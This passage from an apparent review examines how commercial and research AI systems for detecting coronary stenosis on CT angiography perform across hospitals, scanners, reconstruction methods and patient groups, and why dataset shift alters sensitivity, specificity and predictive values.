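C2RG, a model trained on CCTA, had the highest score at every hospital, but its scores ranged only from 0.355 to 0.520, on a scale where an irrelevant report scores 0. Models trained on other kinds of scans often failed to describe the coronary arteries at all, and 98.7% of one model's reports were irrelevant. Some of these models still scored close to C2RG on metrics that compare wording, because a fluent report can resemble a radiologist's while getting the findings wrong.

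The spread in C2RG's scores may partly reflect differences in the hospitals' reports, patients and scan dates, not just how well the model works at new hospitals. At the hospital with the lowest score, 94% of the radiologists' reports located findings only by vessel, and just one of 105 patients had a severe narrowing or a blockage. At the largest hospital, most reports named the segment, 18% of patients had a severe narrowing or a blockage, and the scans dated from 2023 and 2024, about ten years after those at the lowest-scoring hospital. The highest score came from a hospital with only 49 patients.

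## Commercial systems tested across hospitals

Few research models have been tested more than once outside the hospital where they were trained. Commercial systems run at many hospitals, and several teams have compared some of them with catheter angiography, so their results show how much one product's accuracy can vary. Two systems have a series of such tests: CoronaryDoc, made by Shukun Technology in Beijing, and Cleerly's AI-QCT.

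### One Chinese system in six patient groups

Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis includes seven studies of Shukun's software, all of which used ICA as the reference and a 50% cut-off. The smallest, with 50 patients, reports results only per vessel. Among the other six, Xu, He and colleagues' *Diagnostic Accuracy and Generalizability of a Deep Learning-Based Fully Automated Algorithm* (2021) used patients from 27 hospitals, and Han, Jing and colleagues' *Validation of the commercial coronary computed tomographic angiography artificial intelligence* (2023) used patients from four. The remaining four studies each used one hospital: Liu, Tang and colleagues' *Deep learning powered coronary CT angiography for detecting obstructive coronary artery disease* (2021), *Do plaque-related factors affect the diagnostic performance* (2022), and two 2023 studies, by Huang and colleagues and by Han, He and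 colleagues.

| Study | Hospitals | Patients | Patients without a stenosis | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Tang and colleagues | 1 | 165 | 17 | 0.90 | 91% | 82% | 0.86 |
| Han, Jing and colleagues | 4 | 318 | 45 | 0.85 | 90% | 71% | 0.80 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 | 346 | About 145 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% | 0.83 |
| Xu and colleagues | 27 | 527 | 87 | 0.81 | 90% | 55% | 0.73 |
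| Han, He and colleagues | 1 | 200 | About 60 | 0.80 | 93% | 59% | 0.76 |
| *Do plaque-related factors affect the diagnostic performance* | 1 | 306 | About 55 | 0.72 | 86% | 58% | 0.72 |

Specificity varied most. The software wrongly flagged about one in eight healthy patients in Huang and colleagues' study and nearly half in Xu and colleagues'.

The AUCs are harder to compare because the studies did not all calculate them in the same way. Two in the table, 0.72 and 0.83, match the average of sensitivity and specificity, so they probably come from yes-or-no answers, like those of Yang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. The other four are higher than that average, as expected when a study uses the full range of stenosis grades. Xu and colleagues report both kinds for the same patients, 0.81 with the full range and 0.73 with yes-or-no answers. Their yes-or-no AUC is almost the same as the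 0.72 at the bottom of the table, while their full-range AUC is 0.09 higher.

The highest AUC, 0.90, comes from a study by Liu, Tang and colleagues that included very few patients without a stenosis. Its reported percentages are consistent with 148 patients with a stenosis and 17 without, and the software correctly classified 14 of those 17. The resulting specificity of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 94%, so the true value could be close to the lowest specificity in the table or above the highest.

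### The study of 27 hospitals

Xu and colleagues' study is the broadest test of the Shukun system. A team at Beijing Friendship Hospital led the study, and public research funds in China and South Korea paid for it. One of the eight authors worked for Shukun. The team included patients who had ICA within six months of a CCTA. They excluded people with stents, bypass grafts or unusual anatomy, as well as 50 people whose ICA images were incomplete or unreadable. They did not exclude anyone because of a poor CT scan. The CT scans came from five manufacturers' machines.

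The software was trained on 9,425 scans from 45 Chinese hospitals. The paper calls the test data "completely external" but does not state whether any of the 27 test hospitals also supplied training scans, which would make the test internal for those hospitals.

Ten radiologists, working in pairs, read the same CT scans, and ten cardiologists graded the catheter films by eye. Neither group knew the other's results. The cardiologists found a stenosis of 50% or more in 440 of the 527 patients. The software identified 396 of these patients and wrongly flagged 39 of the other 87.

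The comparison with the radiologists depends on how the scans they could not read are counted. In the main analysis, the team estimated the missing readings statistically from details such as the patient's age and the type of scanner. The radiologists then had a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 71% and an AUC of 0.81, and the software had the same AUC. A second analysis counted every unreadable result as an error. The radiologists' sensitivity fell to 54% and their AUC to 0.57, while the software's AUC was 0.73.

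The second rule could not count against the software, because it produced an answer for every patient. But an answer on an unreadable scan may be little better than a guess, whereas a radiologist who calls a scan unreadable warns the treating doctor that the patient needs another test. The first analysis is therefore fairer. In that analysis, the software and the radiologists had similar AUCs, but the software found more disease and produced more false positives.

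That balance would matter more in an ordinary CCTA clinic. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with a stenosis, the software would find 12 more patients with a stenosis than the radiologists and wrongly flag 126 more patients without one. The software and the radiologists might both have higher specificity in such a clinic, because patients referred for ICA tend to have more calcium.

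Per vessel, the software's sensitivity was 66%, so it missed about 286 of 835 diseased arteries. It still found 90% of diseased patients because a patient counts as positive if at least one artery is flagged. The radiologists missed more arteries, with a sensitivity of 59%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the software generalises well because its AUC did not differ significantly by sex, age, region or scanner, but the per-patient AUCs of these subgroups ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. The test also had little statistical power, because only 87 patients had no stenosis, or about 17 in each of the five regions. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.81 in a group that size has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, and two regions would have to differ by about 0.13 for the difference to be statistically significant. The study therefore rules out a collapse in accuracy in any large subgroup,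 but not a smaller drop that would still matter to a hospital.

### What differed besides the hospital

The program, the reference standard and the choice of patients changed along with the hospital, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone.

The program can change considerably under one brand name. The version that Xu and colleagues tested used two V-Net networks, one to find calcified plaque and one to find other plaque, and calculated stenosis from the radius of the plaque and of the vessel on either side. In their 2026 study, Yu and colleagues tested version 5.1.2, which uses a VGG network to find plaque and a U-Net to outline the open channel. The median processing time was 160 seconds in Xu and colleagues' study and the average was 20 seconds in Han, Jing and colleagues' study, although faster computers could explain the difference.

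Version 5.1.2 did better than any entry in the table. In 368 patients from four Chinese hospitals, its accuracy was 95.4% and its specificity was 88%. It misclassified 17 patients, whereas calling everyone diseased would have misclassified 77, since 79.1% of the patients had a stenosis.

Some of the improvement over the earlier studies probably comes from the reference standard. Yu and colleagues used QCA, while Xu and colleagues and Han, Jing and colleagues used cardiologists' visual estimates from the films. Yu and colleagues also recorded visual estimates, so one can calculate how a classifier that matched QCA perfectly would have scored against those estimates.

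| | Visual estimate: 50% or more | Visual estimate: under 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCA: 50% or more | 266 | 25 | 291 |
| QCA: under 50% | 13 | 64 | 77 |
| Total | 279 | 89 | 368 |

A program that always agreed with QCA would have 95% sensitivity (266 of 279) and 72% specificity (64 of 89) against the visual estimates. That specificity is close to the one Han, Jing and colleagues measured. Much of the gap between 88% and the lower figures could therefore exist even if the software had performed equally well everywhere.

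The studies also excluded different scans. Han, Jing and colleagues left out scans that the software could not finish and kept only those in the top two of four quality grades. Yu and colleagues left out only unreadable scans, and Xu and colleagues kept every scan. Specificity was 71%, 88% and 55%, respectively, which partly follows how strict the exclusions were, since the study with no exclusions had the lowest figure. Xu and colleagues' result is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how the software will perform on all its patients.

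Calcium probably makes some scans harder for the software to read, but the evidence conflicts. According to the European Society of Radiology's summary of *Do plaque-related factors affect the diagnostic performance of an AI-CADS?*, calcium and plaque length both affect the software's performance, and a person still needs to check its readings. In Yu and colleagues' patients, too, the AUC tended to fall as calcium rose. Diagnostic Imaging's *Adding AI to CCTA Reduces Reading Time* reports that Liu, Tang and colleagues found no effect of calcium or image quality on the software's performance, but the meta-analysis cites the same study as finding that performance declined with severe calcification or artefacts.

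The share of patients with a stenosis ranged from about 58% in Huang and colleagues' study to 90% in Liu, Tang and colleagues' study. Prevalence does not explain the results by itself, because these two studies had the two highest specificities. Not all the studies are independent, as several author names appear on both Han, He and colleagues' paper and Xu and colleagues' paper.

The Shukun studies also compare the software with radiologists, but one of those comparisons is unreliable. Han, Jing and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85 for the software and 0.61 for radiologists. Their software results list 273 patients with a stenosis and 45 without, which matches the catheter findings, but their radiologist results list 208 and 110, even though the patients and the reference were the same. The 0.61 is therefore not a valid measure of the radiologists' performance. Han, Jing and colleagues work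 at Chinese hospitals and universities, had city research grants and declared no conflicts of interest.

Yu and colleagues' comparison is more careful. Two senior radiologists measured the stenoses on CT by hand with an accuracy of 86%, and two junior ones with 84%. The software's one consistent error was to classify all 25 fully blocked segments as severely narrowed. It requires a continuous path along each artery, so it treats a blocked segment as if a thin channel remained. Either finding would normally lead to ICA, so the harm is probably small, but the software could not have correctly assigned CAD-RADS 5 to any of these patients.

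### The pooled result

Liu and colleagues pooled eight studies and found a per-patient sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 69%. Six are the Shukun studies in the table. The other two are a 301-patient study of AI-QCT and a 50-patient test of Lin and colleagues' research model. The pooled result therefore mainly reflects the performance of Shukun's software, although Liu and colleagues present it as the performance of AI in general.

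The pooled sensitivity is also higher than the sensitivity in six of the eight studies. Across the studies, the models detected about 1,467 of 1,648 patients with disease, or 89%, with some counts estimated from published percentages. The meta-analysis used a statistical model that gives small studies more weight when results vary a lot, so the small test of Lin and colleagues' model, which found all 34 diseased patients, probably raised the pooled figure. The pooled figure's 95% confidence interval, 84% to 98%, includes the 89%.

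The difference between 94% and 89% sensitivity matters when AI is used to rule out disease. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the AI would miss 12 of them at 94% sensitivity and 22 at 89%. NPV would fall from about 98% to 96%.

Liu and colleagues report a low probability of publication bias, but their test of whether small studies gave systematically different results from large ones produced p = 0.04 per patient and 0.05 per vessel. A low p-value in this test suggests that small studies with unfavourable results may be missing, although with so few studies the test is inconclusive.

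All four of the paper's authors worked for Bayer, which sells a contrast dye for CT scans. Bayer would benefit from wider use of CCTA, though it doesn't make the software in these studies.

### AI-QCT from expert agreement to routine patients

Early studies of AI-QCT measured its agreement with experts. In CLARIFY, a 2021 study of 232 patients from several sites, three experienced readers agreed on a grade for each scan. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-QCT came within one CAD-RADS grade of the readers in 98.3% of patients and 99.9% of vessels. These results include any corrections a technician made to the software's outlines.

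A one-grade difference can change a patient's care. If the readers see a 55% stenosis (grade 3) and the software reports 45% (grade 2), the results count as agreement. Yet CAD-RADS advises considering a test of blood flow for grade 3 and no further heart test for grade 2.

Agreement within one grade is also easy to reach when most patients have little disease. According to Verpalen and colleagues, only 5% of the CLARIFY patients had a stenosis of 70% or more. If another 10% had grade 3 and everyone else had grades 0 to 2, a program that gave every patient grade 1 would be within one grade for 85% of them without finding any obstructive stenoses. AI-QCT did much better than that and identified all the patients with severe stenosis, but there were only about 12 of them (5% of 232).

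Later studies used catheter angiography as the reference. Two of them reanalysed scans from CREDENCE, a trial in which patients had both CCTA and catheter angiography. These two studies included largely the same kind of patients, so they are not independent confirmations. In the table, the 81% specificity for Griffin and colleagues' substudy was calculated from its sensitivity, accuracy (86%) and prevalence (39%).

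| Test of AI-QCT | Patients | Cut-off | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDENCE, Lipkin and colleagues (2022) | 301 | 50% | 0.88 | 95% | 63% |
| CREDENCE, Griffin and colleagues (2023) | 303 | 70% | – | 94% | 81% |
| PACIFIC-1 | 208 | 50% | 0.91 | – | – |
| Hassan and colleagues | 70 | 50% | 0.77 | 86% | 43% |
| Hassan and colleagues | 70 | 70% | 0.91 | 86% | 79% |

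Researchers later ran AI-QCT on scans from PACIFIC-1, a prospective study at the Amsterdam University Medical Centers from 2012 to 2014. The 208 consecutive patients had new chest pain and underwent both CCTA and ICA, a design that limits bias from selective referral. PACE-CME's *Performance of AI versus humans in detecting coronary stenosis* (2025), a summary on a medical education site, gives an AUC of 0.91 for AI-QCT, compared with 0.77 for an experienced radiologist and 0.79 and 0.76 for two cardiologists in training.

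The software's lead over the experienced reader did not hold in every analysis. Per vessel, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance. Choi, Seyam and colleagues also report that the software beat this reader only in patients with more plaque than the median. The comparison used one experienced reader at one hospital, and another might have done better or worse.

AI-QCT gave the same CAD-RADS grade as QCA in 98 of 206 patients (48%), while the experienced reader matched QCA in 30% and the two trainees in 19% and 24%. The software's 48% gives a much less favorable impression than CLARIFY's 98.3%.

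Hassan and colleagues, all at the Scripps health system in San Diego, came closest to testing AI-QCT in routine care. They started with 88 consecutive patients who had a CCTA between 2016 and 2018 and ICA within 90 days, then removed 18 who had stents or bypass grafts. They excluded no patients for poor image quality, and only 14 of 998 artery segments. The average calcium score was high, at 639. They included arteries as narrow as 1.5 mm, whereas the CREDENCE substudy by Griffin and colleagues had a 2 mm minimum.

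The published percentages fit only one set of whole-number patient counts at each cut-off. The software detected stenosis of 50% or more in 36 of the 42 patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 12 of the 28 without it. For stenosis of 70% or more, it detected 19 of 22 cases and correctly ruled it out in 38 of 48 patients.

Specificity at the 50% cut-off was 20 percentage points lower than in CREDENCE. The study had only 28 healthy patients, so the real drop could be anything from almost nothing to about 40 points. At the 70% cut-off, specificity was nearly the same as in CREDENCE (79% and 81%). Heavy calcium could produce this pattern if it makes mild narrowings look moderate more often than severe, but the study was too small to analyse patients by calcium score.

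Hassan and colleagues examined each of the software's errors at the 70% threshold. The software missed a severe stenosis in three patients. All three stenoses were in arteries under 2 mm wide and consisted of non-calcified plaque. One had an FFR of 0.77, which indicates restricted blood flow, and the patient received a stent. These were real misses, but a study that excluded arteries under 2 mm might not have counted them.

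Doctors had measured pressure in five of the ten false positives, and four of those five narrowings did limit blood flow. The software's results for these four counted as wrong because QCA put the narrowing below 70%, although the patients had a problem worth finding. This doesn't show that the software can detect limited flow, since few of the other patients had a pressure measurement.

Hassan and colleagues conclude that AI-QCT could help decide who needs invasive coronary angiography (ICA), citing its high negative predictive value. That value was 93% at the 70% stenosis cut-off but 67% at the 50% cut-off, where six of the 18 patients with a negative AI-QCT result had an obstructive stenosis. Doctors had already referred every patient for ICA, so the predictive values don't carry over to an ordinary CCTA clinic.

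### Two systems scored against expert readers

Verpalen and colleagues list three accuracy figures for CorEx, from the company Spimed-AI, for a stenosis of 50% or more: 96% in 53 patients, 84% in 217 emergency patients, and 82% in people awaiting a replacement heart valve. The second and third tests were harder. The emergency patients had scans meant for the aorta, and 63% of the valve patients had obstructive disease on CT, compared with 28% of the first group. The first two results are for version 1.0 and the third is for version 2.0, but the lower third figure does not show that the update made CorEx worse, because the patients also differed.

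Verpalen and colleagues' study, ALERT, took place at the Amsterdam University Medical Center and used no scans from CorEx-2.0's training data. However, one of the two reference readers had helped to train the software. At the 50% cut-off, CorEx-2.0 agreed with that reader on 90% of patients and with the other on 82%. This difference of about four patients is consistent with the software having learned the first reader's habits, but it could also be chance. At the 70% cut-off, the software agreed equally well with both readers.

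ALERT reported a sensitivity of 100% for severe stenosis, based on 14 patients, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was about 77%. The largest error was a false positive. A step-like distortion in the image of one right coronary artery led CorEx-2.0 to report a complete blockage where both readers saw no disease.

The Australian company Artrya makes the system that Ihdayhid and colleagues tested in 769 patients. Five of the 11 authors, including the first and last, held shares in the company, and two of those five were also employees. The team randomly divided the scans into training, validation and test groups, so the test was internal, even though it was large and included several scanners.

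The system's grade matched the expert's exactly in 55.5% of patients and was within one grade in 89.2%. In the remaining 83 patients, the grades differed by two or more. In the most common disagreement, the expert chose grade 1 and the software grade 2, neither of which calls for another heart test.

The system was weaker on severe disease, classing only 60% of the 111 patients with a stenosis of 70% or more as severe. Ihdayhid and colleagues note that it still placed 91% of the 111 at 50% or above, where guidelines call for further investigation. That is a fair defence of a tool used to decide who needs another test, but the software would have placed about ten patients with a severe stenosis below the 50% threshold.

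## How dataset shift and single-centre training change performance

The Shukun studies reported specificities from 55% to 88%, and the change of hospital was only one possible cause. Explaining such a gap requires identifying what changed in the data. A dataset shift can alter the images, the prevalence of disease or the meaning of the label, and each affects different measures of accuracy.

### Three kinds of shift

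Let x be a scan and y its correct label, "stenosis" or "no stenosis". The mix of scans and labels at a hospital can be broken down in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y).

P(x) is how common each kind of scan is, and P(y) is the prevalence of stenosis. P(y|x) is the chance that a scan with a given appearance is labelled "stenosis", and P(x|y) is how common each appearance is among scans with or without stenosis.

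In an image shift (usually called covariate shift), the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a hospital may buy a scanner that produces sharper images. The correct label for a given image is the same as before, but the network was not trained on images like these.

In a prevalence shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. This happens when a classifier moves from patients referred for ICA to patients at an ordinary chest-pain clinic, if the diseased patients in both groups have similar disease.

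In a concept shift, the labelling rule changes, so the same image can receive a different label and P(y|x) changes. A change in prevalence also alters P(y|x), because a doubtful shadow is more likely to be a real stenosis where stenosis is common, but the labelling rule stays the same. Two public datasets provide an extreme example of concept shift. Both contain expert outlines of the arteries in the same 800 scans, but one set outlines the whole vessel and the other only the open channel. According to *An Automated Framework Integrating Deep Learning and Anatomical Reasoning for Cardiac Phenotyping*, the whole-vessel outlines have 3.4 times the volume, and the Dice score between the two sets is 0.42. A network that reproduced one set perfectly would therefore score 0.42 against the other.

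### Prevalence and the predictive values

The table shows how much prevalence matters by applying the pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 69% from Liu and colleagues to 1,000 patients in each of two clinics.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, classifier positive | 188 | 752 |
| Diseased, classifier negative | 12 | 48 |
| Healthy, classifier positive | 248 | 62 |
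| Healthy, classifier negative | 552 | 138 |
| PPV | 188 ÷ 436 = 43% | 752 ÷ 814 = 92% |
| NPV | 552 ÷ 564 = 98% | 138 ÷ 186 = 74% |

A patient with a negative result has a 2% chance of disease in the first clinic and a 26% chance in the second. A doctor could reasonably stop testing in the first clinic but not in the second.

Prevalence can also change within one group of patients when the cut-off for stenosis changes. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Coronary computed tomography angiography analysis using artificial intelligence for stenosis quantification*, tested Infervision's commercial system on 652 patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. Experts found a stenosis of 50% or more in 41.7% of patients and of 70% or more in 15.8%. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% increased specificity from 93.2% to 95.8% but lowered PPV from 90.6% to 80.8%. If prevalence had stayed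 at 41.7%, PPV at the higher cut-off would have been 94%.

Predicted probabilities go wrong in the same way, but a simple correction exists if only the prevalence has changed:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the clinic ÷ odds of disease in training),

where odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Candemir and colleagues' network shows the size of the correction. They trained it on about equal numbers of diseased and healthy examples, although only 11% or 12% of the real arteries were diseased. If its probabilities were accurate for that balanced mix, a prediction of 80% (odds of 4) would correspond to odds of 4 × 0.11 ÷ 0.89 = 0.49 among ordinary arteries, or a probability of 33%.

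### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

Textbooks often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. They stay fixed only if the diseased patients are equally diseased everywhere and the healthy ones equally healthy. Overall sensitivity is an average over grades of disease:

sensitivity = Σ (share of diseased patients in each grade × share detected in that grade).

A hypothetical classifier detects 80% of patients with a stenosis of 50–69% and 98% of those with a stenosis of 70% or more. It correctly classifies as negative 95% of patients with a stenosis below 25% and 60% of those with a stenosis of 25–49%.

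| | Ordinary clinic | Patients referred for ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients: moderate / severe | 70% / 30% | 20% / 80% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 94% |
| Non-obstructive patients: under 25% / 25–49% | 80% / 20% | 30% / 70% |
| Specificity | 88% | 71% |

The classifier performs the same for each grade in both places, but it appears more sensitive and less specific among referred patients. Correcting the predictive values for prevalence alone would therefore give incorrect values.

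Human readers' results vary for similar reasons. *Utility of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography*, a meta-analysis of patients awaiting a replacement heart valve, lists the counts from 20 studies that compared CCTA with ICA at a 50% cut-off. The specificities calculated from those counts range from 11% (8 of 70 patients) to 91% (207 of 228). Scanners and readers also differed, so the mix of patients can't explain the whole range. But knowing that a study enrolled valve patients is clearly not enough to predict its specificity.

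In Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, an estimated 94% of the variation in sensitivity between studies and 82% of the variation in specificity was due to factors other than chance (I²). Specificity in individual studies ranged from 55% to 87%. At a prevalence of 20% and a sensitivity of 94%, that range would give a PPV of 34% to 64%, so the 43% in the earlier table is only a rough guide for any particular clinic.

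### Scanner makers

In a trial covered by AuntMinnie, researchers measured a scanner's effect by scanning the same people twice. They randomly assigned patients already scanned on a Toshiba machine to a second CCTA, about 19 days later, on either the Toshiba or a Siemens machine. Two readers measured plaque with semi-automatic software. The measurements varied by 18.4% between scans on the same machine and by more between scans on different makers' machines. Much of the variation therefore comes from repeating the scan, and changing the scanner adds to it.

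Calcium scores also depend on who made the scanner. Diagnostic Imaging's *Varying CT Systems Varying Risk Classification* reports that using a different manufacturer's scanner would put between 0.5% and 6.5% of people at intermediate risk into another risk category.

The most detailed evidence on a stenosis classifier comes from Jonas, Barkovich and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of scan and patient parameters on the diagnostic performance*. They grouped 303 patients from the CREDENCE trial by scanner and scan settings and compared AI-QCT with QCA at a 50% cut-off. They conclude that none of these factors affected the per-patient results.

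| Scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GE | 24 of 25 (96%) | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| Toshiba | 69 of 74 (93%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Siemens | 71 of 75 (95%) | 33 of 55 (60%) |
| Philips | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Filtered back projection | 24 of 25 (96%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Iterative reconstruction | 143 of 152 (94%) | 65 of 101 (64%) |

Sensitivity was steady across makers, but the specificity results are less conclusive. Specificity differed by 23 percentage points between GE and Siemens (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 39). That comparison was picked out after the fact as the widest gap between makers, excluding Philips, which had only two patients without a stenosis. An overall test across the four makers gave p = 0.13. The maker may have no effect on specificity, or a large one that the study was too small to confirm.

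Even if the gap is real, these data can't show whether the scanner, the reconstruction method or the patients at those hospitals caused it. The counts for filtered back projection, an older way of computing the image than iterative reconstruction, are identical to those for one GE scanner, the LightSpeed VCT, so both were apparently used on the same 50 patients. A technician also reviewed AI-QCT's output and corrected it where necessary, which could have hidden some of the software's sensitivity to image quality. Five of the authors worked for Cleerly or held shares in it.

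### Photon-counting CT

Conventional CT detectors add up the energy of the X-rays that reach them. Photon-counting detectors convert each X-ray photon directly into an electrical signal, which gives finer detail and less noise. Photon-counting images are therefore a shift for a classifier trained on conventional scans, but they should make its task easier.

In *Automated coronary analysis in ultrahigh-spatial resolution photon-counting detector CT angiography*, Kravchenko, Hagar and colleagues (2025) ran one algorithm on conventional and photon-counting scans of the same 32 patients, made within 30 days of each other. Sensitivity was 85% on both, while specificity rose from 91% on the conventional scans to 96% on the photon-counting ones. These figures appear to measure agreement with expert readers, because against ICA the algorithm's sensitivity on the photon-counting scans was 67% and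 its specificity 79%. The comparison is small, but it suggests that dataset shift can improve performance.

Better images are the likely reason. In *Comparison of image quality between photon-counting detector CT and energy-integrating detector*, 30 heart-transplant patients had both kinds of scan, and 90% of artery segments were rated very good or excellent with the photon-counting detector, compared with 71% with the energy-integrating detector.

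A larger study, *Comparative analysis of photon-counting and energy-integrating detector CT* (Boussoussou, Vecsey-Nagy and colleagues, 2025), found that human readers had a per-patient accuracy of 88.1% in 143 people scanned with photon-counting CT and 77.9% in 109 people scanned conventionally. Its results are harder to interpret because the two groups were different people, and all the conventional scans came from one hospital that supplied no photon-counting scans. The groups' calcium levels are also uncertain. The paper gives the conventional group a median calcium score of 461.5 but also says that 55.9% of the group scored 1,000 or more, which is impossible with that median.

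### Reconstruction software

A CT scanner measures, from many angles, how much X-ray energy passes through the body, and software turns those measurements into an image. Filtered back projection does this with a direct formula. Iterative reconstruction starts with a rough image and repeatedly corrects it, and newer methods use a neural network to remove noise. Hospitals also choose a kernel, a filter that sets the balance between sharpness and noise. Because one scan can produce many different images, researchers can change the reconstruction and nothing else.

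Park (2026), in *Feasibility of deep learning-based image reconstruction using TrueFidelity for coronary calcium scoring*, reconstructed the same scan data from 113 patients with both deep learning and filtered back projection. Calcium scores from deep-learning reconstruction were 14.5 points lower on average, but the difference for an individual patient usually ranged from 81.1 points lower to 52.1 points higher. The change in reconstruction alone moved four patients to a lower risk category.

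Smoothing an image can lower its calcium score because the scoring rule uses fixed brightness thresholds. The Agatston score, the usual calcium score, counts only spots of at least 130 Hounsfield units (HU) and multiplies the area of each by a weight based on its peak brightness: 1 for 130–199 HU, 2 for 200–299, 3 for 300–399 and 4 from 400 up. A 10 mm² spot with a peak of 205 HU contributes 20 points, but only 10 if smoothing lowers the peak to 195 HU. Smoothing can also push the edges of the spot below 130 HU, which shrinks the counted area.

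A neural network has no such visible thresholds, so its response to a new reconstruction is harder to predict. Some software uses measurements of the fat around the arteries as a sign of inflammation, and these are even more sensitive to reconstruction than calcium scores. *The pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation in CT strongly depends on kernels* reports that the kernel and the level of iterative reconstruction could change the measured brightness of this fat by up to 33 HU within the same patient, while the range that counts as fat is 160 HU wide, from −190 to −30.

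### Contrast dye

The scan has to start when the dye fills the coronary arteries. If it starts too early or late, or the dye goes in too slowly, the blood is dimmer and harder to tell apart from non-calcified plaque. Jonas and colleagues show one patient whose blood measured 480 HU and another whose blood measured 210 HU. Plaque of about 60 HU would differ from the blood by 420 HU in the first patient and only 150 HU in the second.

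In data from Jonas and colleagues, AI-QCT detected 7 of 10 diseased vessels in patients who received the dye iodixanol and 234 of 254 (92%) in everyone else. They attributed the difference to the injection rate, since the iodixanol patients received 2–3 mL of dye per second instead of the recommended 4–6. That is physically plausible, but the 10 vessels belonged to only five patients, and the software still classified all five as diseased.

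### Heart rhythm

A fast or irregular heartbeat blurs the arteries or makes them look broken where one part of the scan joins the next. Jonas and colleagues found no effect of heart rate, but CREDENCE had excluded people with irregular rhythms, and only eight patients in that comparison had a heart rate above 80 beats per minute.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of one heartbeat acquisition with motion correction algorithm in CCTA*, tested Shukun's CoronaryDoc on 91 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. CoronaryDoc detected 69 of the 77 patients (90%) who had a stenosis of 50% or more on ICA and correctly ruled it out in 8 of the 14 (57%) who did not. PPV was 92% and NPV 50%. Its accuracy was 84.6%, the same as labelling every patient as diseased would have achieved, because 77 of the 91 had disease.

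The evidence that atrial fibrillation explains the specificity of 57% is weak. The estimate comes from only 14 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 79%. The study had no comparison group with a normal rhythm, and Xu and colleagues measured a similar specificity, 55%, for Shukun's software in patients not chosen for their rhythm. Image quality was also good. The scanner captured the whole heart in one beat, software corrected the remaining motion, and both radiologists rated about 96% of the vessels as good or better. The study therefore shows how the software performed with excellent equipment, but provides little evidence about its performance in atrial fibrillation on an older scanner.

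More worryingly, the software correctly graded only 34 of 58 patients with severe stenosis (59%), while a radiologist working with it correctly graded 53 (91%).

Calcium scoring shows the effect of motion more clearly. Gated scans are timed to the heartbeat, while non-gated scans, such as ordinary chest CTs, are not. In *An Automated Framework*, a model trained on gated scans without dye agreed well with the reference risk categories on 116 new gated scans, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) On 210 non-gated scans, kappa fell to 0.57. *A Framework for Cross-Domain Generalization in Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring* (2026) describes a model trained only on non-gated scans. It marked too much calcium on gated scans even though they are sharper, apparently because it had adapted to the blur in its training images.

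### Calcium and stents

Calcium blooming can make a mild narrowing appear to exceed the cut-off. Suppose an artery is 3 mm wide and plaque leaves a channel of 1.8 mm, a stenosis of 40%. If blooming hides another 0.4 mm of the channel, the stenosis appears to be (3 − 1.4) ÷ 3 = 53%. On a sharper scanner, where blooming hides only 0.2 mm, it appears to be 47%, below the cut-off. This fits the view of Mihalcioiu and colleagues that photon-counting CT allows a more precise analysis of the channel. It also means that the effect of calcium depends on the scanner, so a classifier could perform well on heavily calcified arteries at one hospital and poorly on them at another.

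*Artificial Intelligence in Coronary Plaque Characterization* (2026) lists stents, heavy calcium and fast or irregular heartbeats among the factors that can limit CCTA. Stents also bloom, but most tests, including those by Zhu and colleagues and Boussoussou and colleagues, exclude patients who have them. Meng and colleagues included 235 patients with stents, and their software outlined the stents almost perfectly (Dice score 0.96). But all 235 came from the hospital that supplied the training data, and outlining a stent is a different task from finding a new narrowing inside it.

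### How errors pass through a pipeline

Many classifiers depend on earlier steps that find and trace the arteries. If each step succeeds only when the previous one has, the success rates multiply. Four steps that each work on 98% of scans together give a usable result for 92% of scans (0.98⁴). If a new scanner reduces each rate to 85%, only 52% of scans give a usable result.

*An Automated Framework* describes software that outlines the coronary arteries with a neural network, thins the outline to centrelines, and looks for the two openings where the arteries leave the aorta. It then builds a tree from each opening and names the branches. The software counts a tree as a complete candidate if at least 80% of the artery length connects to one of the openings and the outline is in no more than eight pieces.

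| | Internal test | Outside scans, first run | Outside scans, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 160 | 118 | 118 |
| Typical (median) number of pieces | 5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Both openings found | – | 100 (85%) | 98 (83%) |
| Complete candidate trees | 149 (93.1%) | 37 (31.4%) | 54 (45.8%) |

The software found both coronary openings in 100 of the outside scans but completed only 37 arterial trees, so most failures came after that step. The outlines were broken into too many pieces. A gap of a few voxels barely affects a Dice score, but it can disconnect everything downstream.

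The second run used smaller steps as the network moved across the scan. It also kept low-confidence stretches of artery if they touched a high-confidence one, and removed tiny fragments. The developers had fixed these settings on their internal validation scans, so they did not tune the software to the outside hospital. The first run had used larger steps than the internal test, so part of the original drop in performance came from the settings rather than the new scans. Even in the second run, more than half of the artery trees were incomplete.

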